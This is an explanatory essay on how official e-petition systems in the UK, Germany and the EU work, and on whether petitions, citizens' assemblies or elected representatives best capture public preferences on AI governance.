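# E-petitions as a way to gather public preferences on AI governance

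## How an e-petition becomes a political input

An e-petition is a written demand that people support by signing online. Some parliaments and governments run official e-petition systems, websites where a petition that reaches a set number of signatures, the signature threshold, earns an official reply, a hearing or a debate. The Scottish Parliament launched the first such system in 1999, according to the historical study *E-petitions to the UK Parliament from 2011 to 2019*. The UK government, the German federal parliament (the Bundestag) and the European Union have since set up their own.

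People use e-petitions to make demands about pensions, farm subsidies, abortion and now artificial intelligence. AI governance means the laws and institutions that steer how companies and governments build and use AI. Ministers and legislators working on it want to know what the public wants, and may be tempted to treat a petition with a hundred thousand signatures as evidence. How good that evidence is depends partly on the rules for collecting signatures.

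Anyone can also start a petition on a private site such as Change.org, but no public authority has to answer it. The UK's Petitions Committee considers only petitions started on the official site, and the government has to respond only to those, according to UK Parliament's *How petitions work*. The Bundestag's petitions committee likewise does not recognise electronic signatures from private platforms, according to its annual report (Bundestag, 2025). Hülya Düber, who chairs the committee, argued when presenting the following year's report that a private petition may win attention without achieving anything. She said a single petitioner is enough to get a matter examined at the Bundestag, according to osna.fm's *German Parliament Sees 34% Surge in Petitions, Signaling Growing Citizen Engagement*. Düber has an interest in promoting the official service, and a private petition can still work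 through the press or by embarrassing a company.

### The UK Parliament's system

In 2011, the UK's coalition government promised debates for petitions with 100,000 signatures, and in 2012 it added written replies at 10,000, according to UK Parliament's *The history of petitions*. The current petitions site opened in July 2015, a day after the House of Commons set up its first Petitions Committee, and kept both thresholds.

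Only British citizens and UK residents may start or sign a petition, and each person may sign a given petition once. Residents who cannot vote can therefore sign, as can citizens who live abroad. Whoever starts a petition must first find five supporters, and many never do. In the rejected UK Parliament petition *E Petitions are supposed to be a way to raise alarm*, one petitioner complained that the site had hidden 43,225 petitions in 106 days. Commons staff replied that the total included drafts that had never found five supporters and so had not been moderated.

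House of Commons staff then check the text against published standards. Ministers have no part in this, as UK Parliament explained to another petitioner who believed that the government could reword petitions or ignore the ones it disliked. A petition must ask for a specific action from the government or the Commons, on a matter for which one of them is directly responsible. Petitioners may criticise the government as harshly as they like. Staff reject petitions about local matters or matters that belong to the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish governments, along with party political material, unproven statements, references to active court cases, calls for someone to lose a job, jokes, and anything offensive or extreme. The BBC's *The e-petitions sent to government that get rejected* includes a demand to flood the Channel Tunnel.

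A petition demanding that a named AI company withdraw a particular model would probably be rejected, because UK Parliament's *Standards for petitions* exclude calls for action on organisations for which neither the government nor Parliament is responsible. The petitioner could instead ask for a law letting a regulator withdraw such models. Public anger at a company therefore has to reach Parliament as a request to the state. Staff also reject a petition that calls for the same action as one already open, so people who want the same action have to sign the first petitioner's wording. Petitions with overlapping but different demands can be open at the same time, and adding up their signatures to measure concern about AI would count some people several times.

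An accepted petition on UK Parliament's *Petitions* site stays open for six months. At 10,000 signatures, the government publishes a written reply. In April 2026, the site's front page listed 282 petitions with a reply and 20 waiting for one. At 100,000 signatures, the Petitions Committee considers the petition for a debate in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber beside the Commons, as the committee's chair explained in PoliticsHome.

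The committee consists of up to 11 backbench MPs, in proportion to the parties' strength in the Commons. It almost always grants a debate to a petition that reaches 100,000 signatures, but it may decline if MPs have recently debated the issue or will soon. It may also schedule a debate for a petition with fewer signatures. It can also write to the petitioner for more information, take evidence, press ministers for action or pass the topic to another committee. A petition with few signatures can therefore still lead to a debate or other action if it interests the MPs on the committee.

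### The German and European designs

Signature counts matter less in Germany because its constitution, the Basic Law, entitles everyone to petition parliament (Article 17). The petitions committee must accept, examine and answer every valid petition, however few people support it. The committee received 9,260 petitions in 2024. About two thirds were complaints, often about a personal case, and the committee published only 413 petitions online for others to sign.

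A petition to the German Bundestag that gathers enough signatures normally gets a public hearing before the Petitions Committee. The petitioner presents the demand to the committee's MPs and answers their questions, government representatives attend, and parliament broadcasts the session live, as described in the Bundestag's announcement of a hearing on 14 December 2026, *Öffentliche Sitzung des Petitionsausschusses* (2026). When the committee introduced these hearings in 2005, it required 50,000 signatures within three weeks, according to Riehm, Coenen and Lindner's *Zur Öffentlichkeit des Petitionsverfahrens beim Deutschen Bundestag und beim Schottischen Parlament*. It later allowed four weeks. Since 1 July 2024 the threshold has been 30,000 within six weeks, so older studies of German petitions describe a much harder requirement than petitioners face today. Even when a petition reaches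 the threshold, the committee can skip the hearing by a two-thirds vote of the members present.

Axel Echeverria, who spoke for the Social Democrats on petitions, defended the lower threshold in the press release SPD-Fraktion's *Die Ampel modernisiert das Petitionsrecht* (2024), arguing that people should get a hearing whatever their resources and however well organised they are. Four petitions had a hearing in 2024. Eight passed the threshold in the next reporting year, including one for a minimum age of 16 on social media. The lower threshold may explain the rise, but the number of petitions also grew by a third, and two years of totals are not enough to separate the two effects.

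The Bundestag also accepts petitions from a wider range of people and organisations. Petitioners need not be German, live in Germany or be adults, and a German company or association can petition in its own name. People who sign online give their name, postal address and email address.

The European Citizens' Initiative is more demanding. It asks the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose EU legislation. The Commission's *Read how the European citizens' initiative works in this guide* sets out the steps. Seven EU citizens living in seven different member states form a group of organisers and ask the Commission to register the initiative. They then have 12 months to collect one million signatures, with a minimum number in each of at least seven countries. Signatories must be EU citizens of voting age or, in some countries, at least 16. National authorities check the signatures.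 Within three months of submission, the organisers present their case at a European Parliament hearing, and within six months the Commission publishes a formal reply with its reasons.

The Commission might not propose a law, though *Assessing the potential and challenges of the European Citizens' Initiative* (Franzoso, 2025) credits the procedure with raising awareness of key issues. The procedure is also slow, taking 27 months from the first signature to the Commission's reply if organisers use all the time the rules allow: 12 to collect signatures, three to send them for checking, three for the checks, three to submit the initiative and six for the Commission to respond. A demand about a particular AI model would be out of date long before then.

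Set against the population, all these thresholds are small.

| System | Signatures | Time to collect | What they earn | Signers as a share of residents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK Parliament | 10,000 | 6 months | Written government reply | About 1 in 7,000 |
| UK Parliament | 100,000 | 6 months | Consideration for a debate | About 1 in 700 |
| Bundestag | 30,000 | 6 weeks | Public hearing | About 1 in 2,800 |
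| European Citizens' Initiative | 1,000,000, with minimums in 7 countries | 12 months | Parliamentary hearing and formal Commission reply | About 1 in 450 |

### What a signature records

A signature records that one eligible person supported one text. None of the three systems lets anyone sign against a petition. When a British petition reaches 100,000 signatures, about 1 in 700 residents has signed it. The total doesn't distinguish between the opponents, people who don't care, people who have never heard of the petition and supporters who didn't get round to signing among the rest. Opponents can start a counter-petition, but the difference between the two totals would reflect the campaigns as much as public opinion.

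A signature count also leaves out people's reasons for signing. Suppose a petition calls for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. An illustrator who fears for her income and an engineer who fears that companies will lose control of their systems would each add one signature, although different laws would satisfy them. Someone who shares both fears but thinks a pause is the wrong remedy would have nothing to sign. The petition does briefly state the petitioner's own reasons. The Bundestag's portal also has a forum where people can debate each published petition, and the committee uses these discussions to gather information, but objections there do not reduce the number of signatures.

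### Four things a policymaker may want to learn

A policymaker reading a petition may want to learn which issues to take up, how many people agree with the demand, how strongly they feel about it, or what they would think after studying it. These questions are easy to confuse, but a petition is much better evidence for some than for others.

Agenda-setting is influence over which issues decision-makers take up, as distinct from what they decide. Petitions suit this purpose because enough signatures can show that officials have overlooked a problem that deserves time in Parliament, and it hardly matters whether the signatories are representative of the country. The EESC, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil-society groups, similarly describes the European initiative as "not just another right of petition" but a way for citizens to influence what the institutions discuss next.

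The number of people who agree is a different kind of quantity, because it is a share of a whole population. The total on a petition is roughly

signatures = adults × share who agree × share of those who sign

and a policymaker sees only the left-hand side. In a country of 50 million adults, 100,000 signatures could mean that half the population agrees and 0.4 per cent of those people signed. They could equally mean that 5 per cent agree and 4 per cent of them signed. The same total fits a popular cause that few people heard about and an unpopular one with an energetic following.

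People decide for themselves whether to take part (self-selection), so the people officials hear from may differ from the rest. Participation bias is the resulting difference between those who take part and the whole population. Representativeness is how closely a group matches the population, both in who its members are and in what they think. A group can match in one respect but not the other. If the signers of the AI petition matched the country exactly in age, sex, region and education, they would still all favour a pause, because that is why they signed. Their number would not show what share of the country agrees with them.

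In a representative survey, the pollster draws or weights the sample to match the population. Everyone in the sample gets the same question, so the results include opponents and undecided people as well as supporters.

A petition gives slightly more information about how strongly people feel. Signing takes some effort, so signers presumably care more than people who saw the petition and moved on. But the effort is slight, and each signature counts once, whether the signer has campaigned on the issue for years or clicked a link from a friend. The choice of site may add a clue. Corinna Rüffer, a Green member of the Bundestag's committee, pointed to two hearings on a single Monday, each backed by more than 300,000 signers, and argued that these people had passed over other platforms because they hoped for a serious decision. Her explanation is plausible, but it doesn't distinguish committed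 signers from casual ones.

Petitions are least able to record what people would think after studying a question. Signers need not have read anything beyond the demand itself, including opposing arguments, and on a technical subject such as the testing of AI models, many will have had no reason to. Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lot, give them evidence and time to discuss it, and collect their recommendations. These recommendations come from a small group that now knows more about the subject than the wider public, and the two may disagree.

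## The case for petitions as an open channel

Petitioners make a claim on people in power and ask others to back it. They are not trying to measure public opinion, so someone can defend petitions while accepting that a signature count measures it poorly. *What's the point of petitions?* (Bocking-Welch, Huzzey and colleagues, 2024), a history of British petitioning over the last century, contrasts petitions with votes, consultations and opinion polls, where people have to wait for an invitation. Petitions let them "press claims without prior permission". The book argues that no institution can speak for all of the people all of the time, and that petitioners compete with MPs, parties and the press to speak for them.

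Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, takes a similar view in Democracy Paradox's *Daniel Carpenter Revisits the Petition in 19th Century America* (2021). He says anyone should be able to bring a grievance to the seat of power and expect a hearing, though not necessarily the thing they ask for. On this view, signers don't need to resemble the country any more than plaintiffs in a lawsuit do, but somebody has to find out whether their complaint has merit. People who defend a petition on these grounds can't also cite the number of signatures as proof that the country agrees with them.

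Petitions mattered most when few people could vote. Between 1780 and 1918, the House of Commons received more than a million of them, with 165 million signatures, according to *A Nation of Petitioners* (Miller, 2024). The Chartists, a working-class movement that demanded the vote in the 1830s and 1840s, collected millions of signatures even though they knew Parliament would probably refuse. *Parliamentary petitions and public engagement* (Leston-Bandeira, 2019) points out that canvassing for signatures still won them recruits.

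Almost every adult citizen can now vote, which weakens the argument that petitions give a voice to people excluded from voting. But people went on petitioning after they had won the vote. Bocking-Welch and colleagues report that the Commons abolished its petitions committee in 1974 for lack of business, but that people were sending petitions to Downing Street, councils and other authorities instead. In polls from the later twentieth century, signing a petition was the only political activity apart from voting that a majority of British people said they had done.

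### Who chooses the question

Anyone can start a petition on a subject that officials have never considered. In a survey, by contrast, a pollster writes the questions, and the organisers of a citizens' assembly usually settle its topic before they choose its members by lot.

*Agenda Democracy* (Carpenter, 2022) gives a theoretical basis for this advantage. It builds on the democratic theorist Robert Dahl's view that the people must decide which matters come up for decision. Carpenter considers an agenda more democratic the more closely it matches the people's own and the more they can contest and change it. One of his tests is whether a minority that is large, or whose rights are under threat, can get its issue raised.

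Elections often fail that test, he argues. Party leaders keep awkward issues off the floor, and lobbyists for wealthy interests take up legislators' limited time. Before the Civil War, American parties kept slavery off the floor, and many people assumed that legislatures could not or should not interfere with it. Antislavery campaigners petitioned legislatures to take up the issue.

Carpenter's article is a review of theory and history, and he does not test whether modern e-petitions open up agendas. Leston-Bandeira came closer to doing so. As a research fellow with the Commons Petitions Committee in 2016 and 2017, she observed 55 meetings, debates and evidence sessions and interviewed six MPs, six petitioners and five parliamentary staff. She also analysed documents and official figures from the 2015–17 Parliament. She then sorted what a petitions system can do into four kinds of role:

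- linkage, which connects people with Parliament, for example by teaching them how it works or giving them an outlet for anger
- campaigning, which includes spreading a cause and bringing its supporters together
- scrutiny, which includes raising neglected issues and making ministers answer questions
- policy, which runs from prompting a review to changing a law.

The UK system mainly performed linkage roles, followed by scrutiny roles. One scrutiny role is what she calls the "fire alarm", in which the public alerts Parliament to a problem it would otherwise miss. Her best example is a petition to stop employers requiring women to wear high heels. The committee held an inquiry into the issue, which some had thought trivial, and found that discriminatory dress codes mostly affected women in insecure jobs. The Equality Act was not fully protecting these women, and employment tribunal fees were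 part of the reason they did not bring cases. MPs usually hear about problems from their own constituents, and this one was spread too thinly across the country to stand out in any constituency.

For *The value of 'between-election' political participation*, Matthews (2020) surveyed 64 MPs and interviewed 15 MPs and 17 officials. Two thirds of the surveyed MPs agreed that e-petitions are a useful way for people to make their concerns heard, and about half agreed that e-petitions let the public influence Parliament's agenda. However, only a tenth of MPs answered the survey, and 79 per cent of those had taken part in a petition debate, so they were probably more interested in petitions than their colleagues.

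Petitions are less open than the theory suggests. Staff rejected 65.5 per cent of those submitted in the 2015–17 Parliament. Only the person who starts a petition chooses the question, and the other signers respond to it much as they would in a survey. Pollsters can also ask open questions, such as what the country's most important problem is, although a one-word answer like "jobs" is far less specific than a petition.

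An open channel also admits demands that officials should refuse. Bocking-Welch and colleagues describe a long tradition of petitions to keep people out, including one that 53 tenants of a London estate signed in 1985 to stop an Asian family from moving into their block. The Commission for Racial Equality won an injunction against the tenants.

### Strength of feeling

Suppose that 60 per cent of people mildly favour letting schools use AI to mark exams and 10 per cent are horrified by the idea. A survey that asks only whether people are for or against counts everyone equally. Pollsters can ask how strongly people feel, but ticking "strongly" takes almost no effort, and some respondents may never have thought about the subject before. Someone who signs a petition has at least decided to act. According to Bocking-Welch and colleagues, many signers wanted to express a view or do their duty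 and did not expect their own signature to decide the outcome.

Critics reply that signing is now too easy to mean much, and call it "slacktivism", activism that demands no effort. The MPs Matthews interviewed were divided. One complained that people can just keep clicking, and another thought that popular petitions reflect passing fashion more than real strength of feeling. A third called signing "a low-level action that indicates support" and saw nothing wrong with that.

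The critics are largely right that a signature, which takes a few clicks, shows only that the signer cares at least a little. Making it harder to sign would make each signature better evidence of strong feeling, but it would also shut out people with little time or confidence, and openness is the main argument for having petitions.

Petitioners themselves give much better evidence of strong feeling. Among the animal-welfare campaigners Martin (2025) interviewed for *E-petitioning Parliament*, one emailed all 650 MPs and another spent days at a time in Portcullis House, a parliamentary office building, to catch MPs in person. These efforts show how much a few people care, but they are little help in judging the feelings of the thousands who signed.

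### Publicity, allies and access

The political scientist David Karpf answers the charge of slacktivism differently. He argues that critics judge the petition on its own, although campaigners use it as one part of a larger effort to pressure decision-makers. Campaigners took this view before petitions moved online. In 1983, the newspaper of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament described the group's petition as "largely irrelevant" in itself but useful as "an enabling tool".

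Wright (2015), in *'Success' and online political participation*, found support for Karpf among people who had started petitions on the Downing Street website. The site ran from 2006 to 2010 and promised an official reply to petitions that reached 500 signatures. Wright interviewed or surveyed people whose petitions had passed that number, including 82 who had named an affiliation, such as a campaign group, a business or "mother".

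Few of the petitioners judged their petition only by whether the government changed its policy. They also counted press coverage, new members, contact with MPs or ministers, and learning that other people cared about the issue. Robert Warner, a retired man, asked for a new public holiday in November and gathered more than half a million signatures. The government instead created an Armed Forces Day on a summer Saturday, but Warner still thought the response was fair.

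Most of the petitioners were much less happy with the official replies, which they found late, dismissive or evasive. Wright used text-matching software and found that more than 40 replies were at least 95 per cent similar to another reply. Around 300 petitions, with over 750,000 signatures in total, never received the reply they were due. One petitioner whom MPs and ministers had ignored decided not to vote for anybody. Defenders of petitions mainly promise people a hearing, so a careless reply damages their case more than a refusal does.

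Wright's petitioners may also have been making the best of a disappointment. He acknowledges that low expectations helped them feel successful. He did not study people who only signed petitions, or petitioners who fell short of 500 signatures.

Martin looked more closely at what petitioners gain from an official system. She studied five animal-welfare petitions to the UK Parliament. Animal welfare was the most common subject, apart from Covid-19, among petitions with at least 10,000 signatures. Between July 2023 and March 2024 she interviewed 16 petitioners and campaigners, six MPs and one member of the House of Lords, and analysed documents and social media posts.

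The petitioners cared less about the official reply and the debate than about winning over one or two MPs. MPs mostly answer only their own constituents, but a petition and a social media following helped campaigners reach other MPs. Three petitioners later worked with an MP on a private member's bill (one introduced by an MP outside the government), although none of the bills had progressed when Martin interviewed the petitioners. Two others often met ministers and civil servants. Only one of the five petitions had led to a change in the law.

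One MP told Martin the petition he had supported had changed little "if anything". He said the petitioner had persuaded him by lobbying him in person, which he considered a better way to influence Parliament. He may be right about his own case, but most of the petitioners had already campaigned on their issue, and they overwhelmingly said they had started a petition because other channels were exhausted. Martin chose cases that showed a range of activity in Parliament and the media, so her findings show how a petition can help campaigners gain access, but not how often it does.

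### Whether thresholds reward the organised

If petitions work as part of a campaign, they may work best for people who already know how to run one. In Matthews's survey, 61 per cent of MPs saw a risk that organised interests would capture e-petitions. One MP said that the people in the city who signed a 2019 petition to cancel Brexit lived roughly in the half that was already constantly emailing MPs. Martin also wonders whether people familiar with Parliament gain the most from petitions and whether the most alienated people are the most likely to be disappointed.

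Wright's figures are a partial reply. Individuals who named no affiliation started 19 of the 20 most-signed petitions on the Downing Street site, and a formal group directly sponsored only one of the top 50. *Populism and Downing Street E-petitions*, Wright's separate analysis of more than 33,000 petitions, found that many formal groups chose not to use the site.

But petitions from organised interests still collected more signatures on average, and petitioners without an affiliation may still have had help. Regional television covered Warner's petition, for example. Signatures also attract more signatures, because the UK Parliament's site makes a petition more visible as its total grows, as Leston-Bandeira notes.

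The Petitions Committee can make up for some of this by acting on smaller petitions. It opened an inquiry into funding for brain tumour research when the petition had just over 10,000 signatures, and the government later changed its position. But full inquiries are rare. The committee completed two in the 2015–17 Parliament, when 487 petitions reached 10,000 signatures.

Defenders can also fairly argue that without petitions, people would still compete for legislators' attention through lobbying, where money and contacts matter at least as much. Signature thresholds do favour organised groups, but a retired man with an email account has a better chance of reaching 100,000 signatures than of hiring a lobbyist.

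### What this implies for AI

The argument from an open agenda is especially strong for AI because few AI issues have reached election manifestos, and voters can't choose between parties on a question that no party has addressed. Animal welfare is a useful comparison. Martin reports that MPs receive a lot of mail about it but that it rarely appears on the Commons' official list of business, and that petitions give campaigners a way to raise it.

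Carpenter says that handing a subject over to experts or markets also restricts the agenda, though there may be good reasons for doing it. AI is an obvious case, since companies and their engineers make most of the decisions about which systems to build and how fast. Officials can also narrow the agenda by calling an option unrealistic. Carpenter's example is a carbon tax, and a pause in AI development could meet the same response. If a British petition for a pause reached 10,000 signatures, the government would have to explain in writing why it disagreed.

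Some harms from AI may be spread thinly across the country, as in the high-heels case. If recruitment software wrongly rejected a few dozen applicants in each constituency, individual MPs would probably not see a pattern, but a national petition could bring the applicants together. People too young to vote could also raise problems, at least in Germany, where children can petition the Bundestag.

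Petitions depend on people noticing the problem. Women knew when an employer had told them to wear high heels, but a job applicant may never learn that software screened her out. Ministers therefore can't take the lack of a petition as a sign that the software works well.

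## The cases for citizens chosen by lot and for elected representatives

If a petition to pause AI development reaches its signature threshold, someone still has to judge whether a pause would work and whether the country wants one. Critics of petitions doubt that the signers can speak for the public on these questions. Some would give the decision to citizens chosen by lot, with time and evidence to consider it. Others would leave it to elected representatives, who can take petitions into account and whom voters can remove.

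### Why choose people by lot?

The best-known advocates of citizens chosen by lot are James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford who developed the Deliberative Poll, and Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefings, discuss the subject in moderated groups, question experts and answer the questionnaire again. A citizens' assembly usually meets for longer and agrees on recommendations.

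Supporters of choosing citizens by lot start from equality. In a lottery, a night-shift cleaner and a professional lobbyist have the same chance of being invited. Both can also sign a petition, but the lobbyist is far more likely to hear about it or to have started it. A lottery also makes it hard for a party or company to get its own people selected. Equal chances don't guarantee a balanced group, however, because most people who are invited decline.

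Advocates of choosing citizens by lot also argue that assembly members are likely to be better informed than voters. One vote among millions will almost never change a result, so voters have little reason to study a complicated policy, and Fishkin thinks ordinary polls mostly measure their impressions of headlines. One member of a 150-person assembly has a much better chance of affecting the outcome, and the organisers supply the evidence and the time to read it.

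Assembly members also have to explain their views to people who disagree with them, which petition signers never have to do. Advocates conclude that an assembly's final views show what the whole country would think if everyone had the same opportunity.

Those views can differ a lot from the ones people arrive with. In 2011, Japan's government was considering replacing its state pension with individual investment funds. In a Deliberative Poll on the idea, support fell from 69 per cent to 29 per cent once participants had thought about bearing the investment risk themselves. Many became more willing to pay a higher consumption tax to support the existing system. A petition for the funds might have collected many signatures from people who would have changed their minds after deliberating.

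In her latest book, reviewed in The Nation (2026), Landemore calls electoral democracy "beyond repair". She would have large groups chosen by lot make laws rather than only give advice. Citizens could put proposals to these groups, and the most important questions would go to referendums. Elections would be optional. In a symposium, introduced by Mansbridge, on her earlier book *Open Democracy*, Landemore conceded that countries with established elections would probably end up with a mixture.

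### How well do assemblies perform?

Landemore argues in Next Big Idea Club's *What If We Fired All the Politicians?* that hundreds of experiments have produced fairer and more widely accepted policies than politicians do. She is a committed advocate and served on the governance committee of a French assembly on end-of-life care, according to Chwalisz in *Politics Without Politicians*.

The evidence is more mixed than Landemore's summary of it. At the symposium, Christopher Achen, a political scientist at Princeton, said that decades of research on juries and other small groups had found serious failures of reasoning, including groupthink, and that admirers of assemblies mostly ignored this research. Landemore replied with research on public deliberation itself. In a randomised trial, deliberation increased participants' knowledge of the evidence. A comparison of debates about abortion found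 better reasoning in an Irish citizens' assembly than in an Irish parliamentary committee. Her evidence is more relevant than his, because trained moderators and balanced briefings are supposed to prevent the failures Achen describes. But the Irish study compared only one assembly with one committee.

They also disagreed about results. Landemore cited the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which has documented more than 600 assemblies and similar processes. Authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations in 81 per cent of the 55 cases with data. Those 55 are fewer than a tenth of the total, and may be the ones where officials had progress to report. Accepting a recommendation is also easier than carrying it out.

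Achen pointed out that Irish assemblies had led to reforms on same-sex marriage, abortion and blasphemy, but that none of their 50 other proposals had become law, and no proposal from the assemblies in Iceland and three Canadian provinces had either. Landemore replied that at least a quarter of the French climate convention's recommendations had become law. Both may be right, since Achen's count left out France.

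Achen thinks even the Irish successes prove little, because polls already showed majorities for same-sex marriage and abortion reform. In his view, politicians used the assemblies to avoid blame for defying the Catholic Church. Landemore says that if politicians wouldn't act without an assembly, then the assembly mattered. She has a good point, but on her account Ireland shows that an assembly can get politicians to act on something most people already want. The Irish case tells us much less about whether an assembly can work out what people would want on a subject they have barely considered.

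### Why AI appeals to advocates of assemblies

Many people have not settled their views on AI governance questions, such as whether companies should have to test a model before releasing it. A survey's percentages will therefore include some guesses, and a petition will record only people who already feel sure. Advocates of citizens' assemblies think an assembly could give people a chance to form a view before anyone counts it.

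Landemore and Peter MacLeod, who has spent more than twenty years putting public deliberation into practice in Canada, also doubt that politicians can govern AI well. In *Does 21st Century Politics Still Need Politicians?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026), they argue that the present political system can't deliver the future that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has promised, in which AI benefits all Canadians. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) argues more cautiously that developing AI for society's benefit requires society's participation, and suggests assemblies as an experiment. The group Connected by Data has proposed five ways to organise them, including a global assembly on AI and citizens' reviews of AI summits, according to The Living Library.

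But if members arrive knowing little, they depend heavily on whoever writes the briefing and picks the experts. AI experts disagree about basic matters, such as how likely a catastrophe is, and companies hold much of the evidence. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes assemblies on consent to the use of data, cites research showing that elites can't easily manipulate deliberating groups by how they frame an issue. This suggests that members are fairly resistant to slanted arguments, but it doesn't help those who never see the relevant evidence.

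Ethan Leib, a law professor who took part in the symposium, also suspects that citizens do better with a single, well-defined question, like those juries decide, than with open-ended lawmaking. An assembly could more easily decide whether police should use facial recognition than write an AI act.

### The argument for elected representatives

People who want elected representatives to decide can welcome assemblies and petitions, provided that neither makes the final decision. Voters elect a parliament and can replace its majority a few years later, but they cannot vote out the members of an assembly, who disperse when it finishes.

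In GLOBALCIT's *Representing European citizens*, a debate about creating a citizens' assembly for the EU, one contribution argues that the assembly should only advise the European Parliament. It warns that if a few people chosen by lot could overrule the Parliament, everyone else would lose their say, both as voters and through the people they elected.

It is also not entirely clear whom assembly members speak for. Leib noted that 35 per cent of members of the French climate convention said they spoke only for themselves, while just 22 of the 150 said they spoke for the public. He would have assembly members swear an oath, as jurors do. MPs often serve their party or their own careers, but voters can punish them for it.

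On this view, public input is information for the people who decide. Matthews surveyed British MPs to find out whether they use petitions that way. The Commons Petitions Committee hosted her research, and its officials helped to design the survey. Starting in November 2018, she sent it to every MP. Of the 64 who replied, 98 per cent had heard from a constituent or local group about a petition, and 30 per cent had put a written or oral question to ministers because of one. But none of the respondents on select committees, which scrutinise government departments, could recall their committee basing an inquiry on a petition.

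23 per cent agreed that petitions affect government policy, and 41 per cent disagreed. In interviews between May and August 2019, one MP described petitions as vanishing into "a parliamentary black hole". Another called them a "lightning conductor", because they let people feel they have had a say without committing the government to anything. Several MPs worried that campaign groups encouraged signers to expect a quick policy change, and that disappointment would deepen their distrust.

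Others saw more value in the debates, because a minister has to attend and prepare answers. After a debate on brain tumour research, an official was fairly sure that the families' stories had moved the minister to announce something that was not in his speech.

All the MPs interviewed stressed the importance of direct contact with constituents, and nearly all thought it the best way for people to be heard. One said that someone who visited in person was more likely to win lasting support than a petition, which "comes across the desk, goes out the other". One of the officials interviewed saw the effect every Monday, when MPs sent in many parliamentary questions about problems constituents had raised the previous Friday.

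The petitions site does not tell MPs which of their constituents have signed. Some MPs wanted to contact signers. Others said their staff already had too much work, and some feared that parties would use the names for electioneering.

MPs also worried that petitions "amplify the voices of those who already shout the loudest", as Matthews summarises it. Two thirds of those surveyed agreed that petitions do not engage everyone equally, although 58 per cent also agreed that petitions give all members of the public a voice. Both can be true if anyone can sign but some groups rarely do. One MP blamed lobbying organisations with large databases and was certain that many signers "haven't the foggiest clue what they're signing".

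The interviews took place a few months after a petition to cancel Brexit passed six million signatures, which may have made these complaints stronger. MPs also have an interest in the answer, because petitions let people bypass them. Matthews links her findings to earlier research in which political leaders valued public input but did not want to share power.

Direct contact has much the same problem as petitions, since people also choose whether to visit their MP. An MP's advice sessions may reach some people whom petitions miss, because people go there for help with housing or benefits. But Matthews did not study who attends, and few people are likely to go to discuss the regulation of AI models, so an MP who relies on these conversations will hear about AI mainly when it has already harmed someone.

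### Lafont's objection to following an assembly

The philosopher Cristina Lafont supports public deliberation but thinks giving assemblies the power to decide would make a country less democratic. Her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* is the best-known statement of this objection. Her earlier essay *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017) sets out the main steps of the argument.

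Advocates say that an assembly chosen by lot both mirrors the public and filters out ill-informed opinion. Lafont argues that they can't use both claims to justify giving it power. A good random sample does mirror the public before discussion starts, but the discussion is meant to change members' minds, and once it does, their views no longer match the public's. If advocates rely instead on the members' better judgement, they have to explain why experts shouldn't decide, and why uninformed people should vote in elections at all.

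Suppose an assembly votes by 60 per cent to 40 to let police use facial recognition. Because people who heard the same evidence disagreed, someone who was not invited can't tell which side she would have joined. Accepting the result therefore means deferring to people who may not share her values. Lafont calls this blind deference and contrasts it with trusting an organisation such as Oxfam on poverty, because a supporter of Oxfam has some idea of what it stands for.

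Lafont also expects policies made this way to be fragile. If an assembly quietly stops politicians from introducing harsher prison sentences, the public has learned nothing, and the next horrific crime can revive demand for them. Persuading the public takes longer but can settle the question.

Fishkin replies that the deference need not be blind, because a well-run project will show people why the participants changed their minds. He adds that a government has to follow some majority, and asks whether anyone would rather convict a defendant on the jurors' vote before the trial than on their vote after it. This is a strong argument against relying on ordinary polls. But jurors mainly decide what happened, whereas a decision about facial recognition also depends on how much people value privacy.

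Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, answers that knowing the reasons for a decision is different from having control over it. Someone who reads an assembly's reasons and agrees with them is relying on her own judgement, while someone who follows the assembly without reading them does not know whether she would have agreed.

Jane Mansbridge, a political scientist at Harvard, suggested that citizens do not defer blindly to an assembly if they authorise it and can withdraw its authority. Lafont replied that by this standard a dictatorship would be democratic as long as people could end it later. The comparison is harsh, since an assembly on one issue has far less power than a dictator, but it shows that consenting to a process is different from having a say in its decisions.

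Robert Goodin raised a harder problem for Lafont by arguing that anyone who accepts majority rule also has to accept decisions they oppose. She answers that constitutional democracies don't treat a majority as sufficient when basic rights are at stake. People on the losing side can go to court, get a reasoned ruling and use it to reopen the argument.

Another reply is to give an elected body a check on the assembly. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on a blog that favours selection by lot, suggests pairing a citizens' chamber with an elected chamber so that the public could examine each bill before it became law. This would restore some control, but the assembly would no longer have the final say.

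Ordinary people may be less troubled than Lafont. James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien found that survey respondents were more willing to accept an assembly's outcome when they saw its members as people like themselves, even after accounting for whether they liked the outcome. But respondents also wanted the assembly to include both people who were like them in ways relevant to the issue and people from the opposing camp. Lafont says that people's willingness to accept a decision can't settle whether it is legitimate. But that willingness matters to a minister, who needs a good argument for a policy and also needs people to accept it.

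The dispute is much smaller when assemblies only advise. Lafont would use them to challenge settled majority opinion, to expose a government that ignores what people want, and to warn the public about issues on which it has no opinion yet. She gives gene editing as an example of such an issue, and AI is an equally good one. She would have the assembly identify the decisions that the public needs to debate, while Fishkin would also treat its conclusions as a guide to policy.

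Politicians can also sit in the assembly. The Irish convention that considered same-sex marriage had 33 parliamentarians alongside 66 citizens chosen by lot. Matthews notes that some researchers see this as a key reason many of its proposals went ahead, although others disagree.

### The facts in dispute

Part of this argument is about values. No survey can show whether people are entitled to control over a decision or only to a fair chance of being chosen to make it. But the defenders of petitions, assemblies and elected representatives also rely on claims that evidence can support or undermine:

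- Petition signers may differ from the rest of the public in more than their support for the demand. If they are mostly educated people who already contact their MPs, the MPs' complaint is justified, and petitions are a less open channel than their defenders suggest.
- Organised campaigns may account for much of a petition's total. In that case a large number reveals more about a mailing list than about the strength of public concern.
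- People may already have firm views about AI. If they do, a good survey could report them at a fraction of an assembly's cost. If their answers shift with the wording of the question, the case for giving people time and evidence is stronger.
- Petitions may rarely change policy, although defenders who promise people only a hearing can live with that.
- The people who accept an invitation to an assembly may differ from those who decline. Selection by lot loses much of its advantage over petitions if both end up with the same sort of volunteer.
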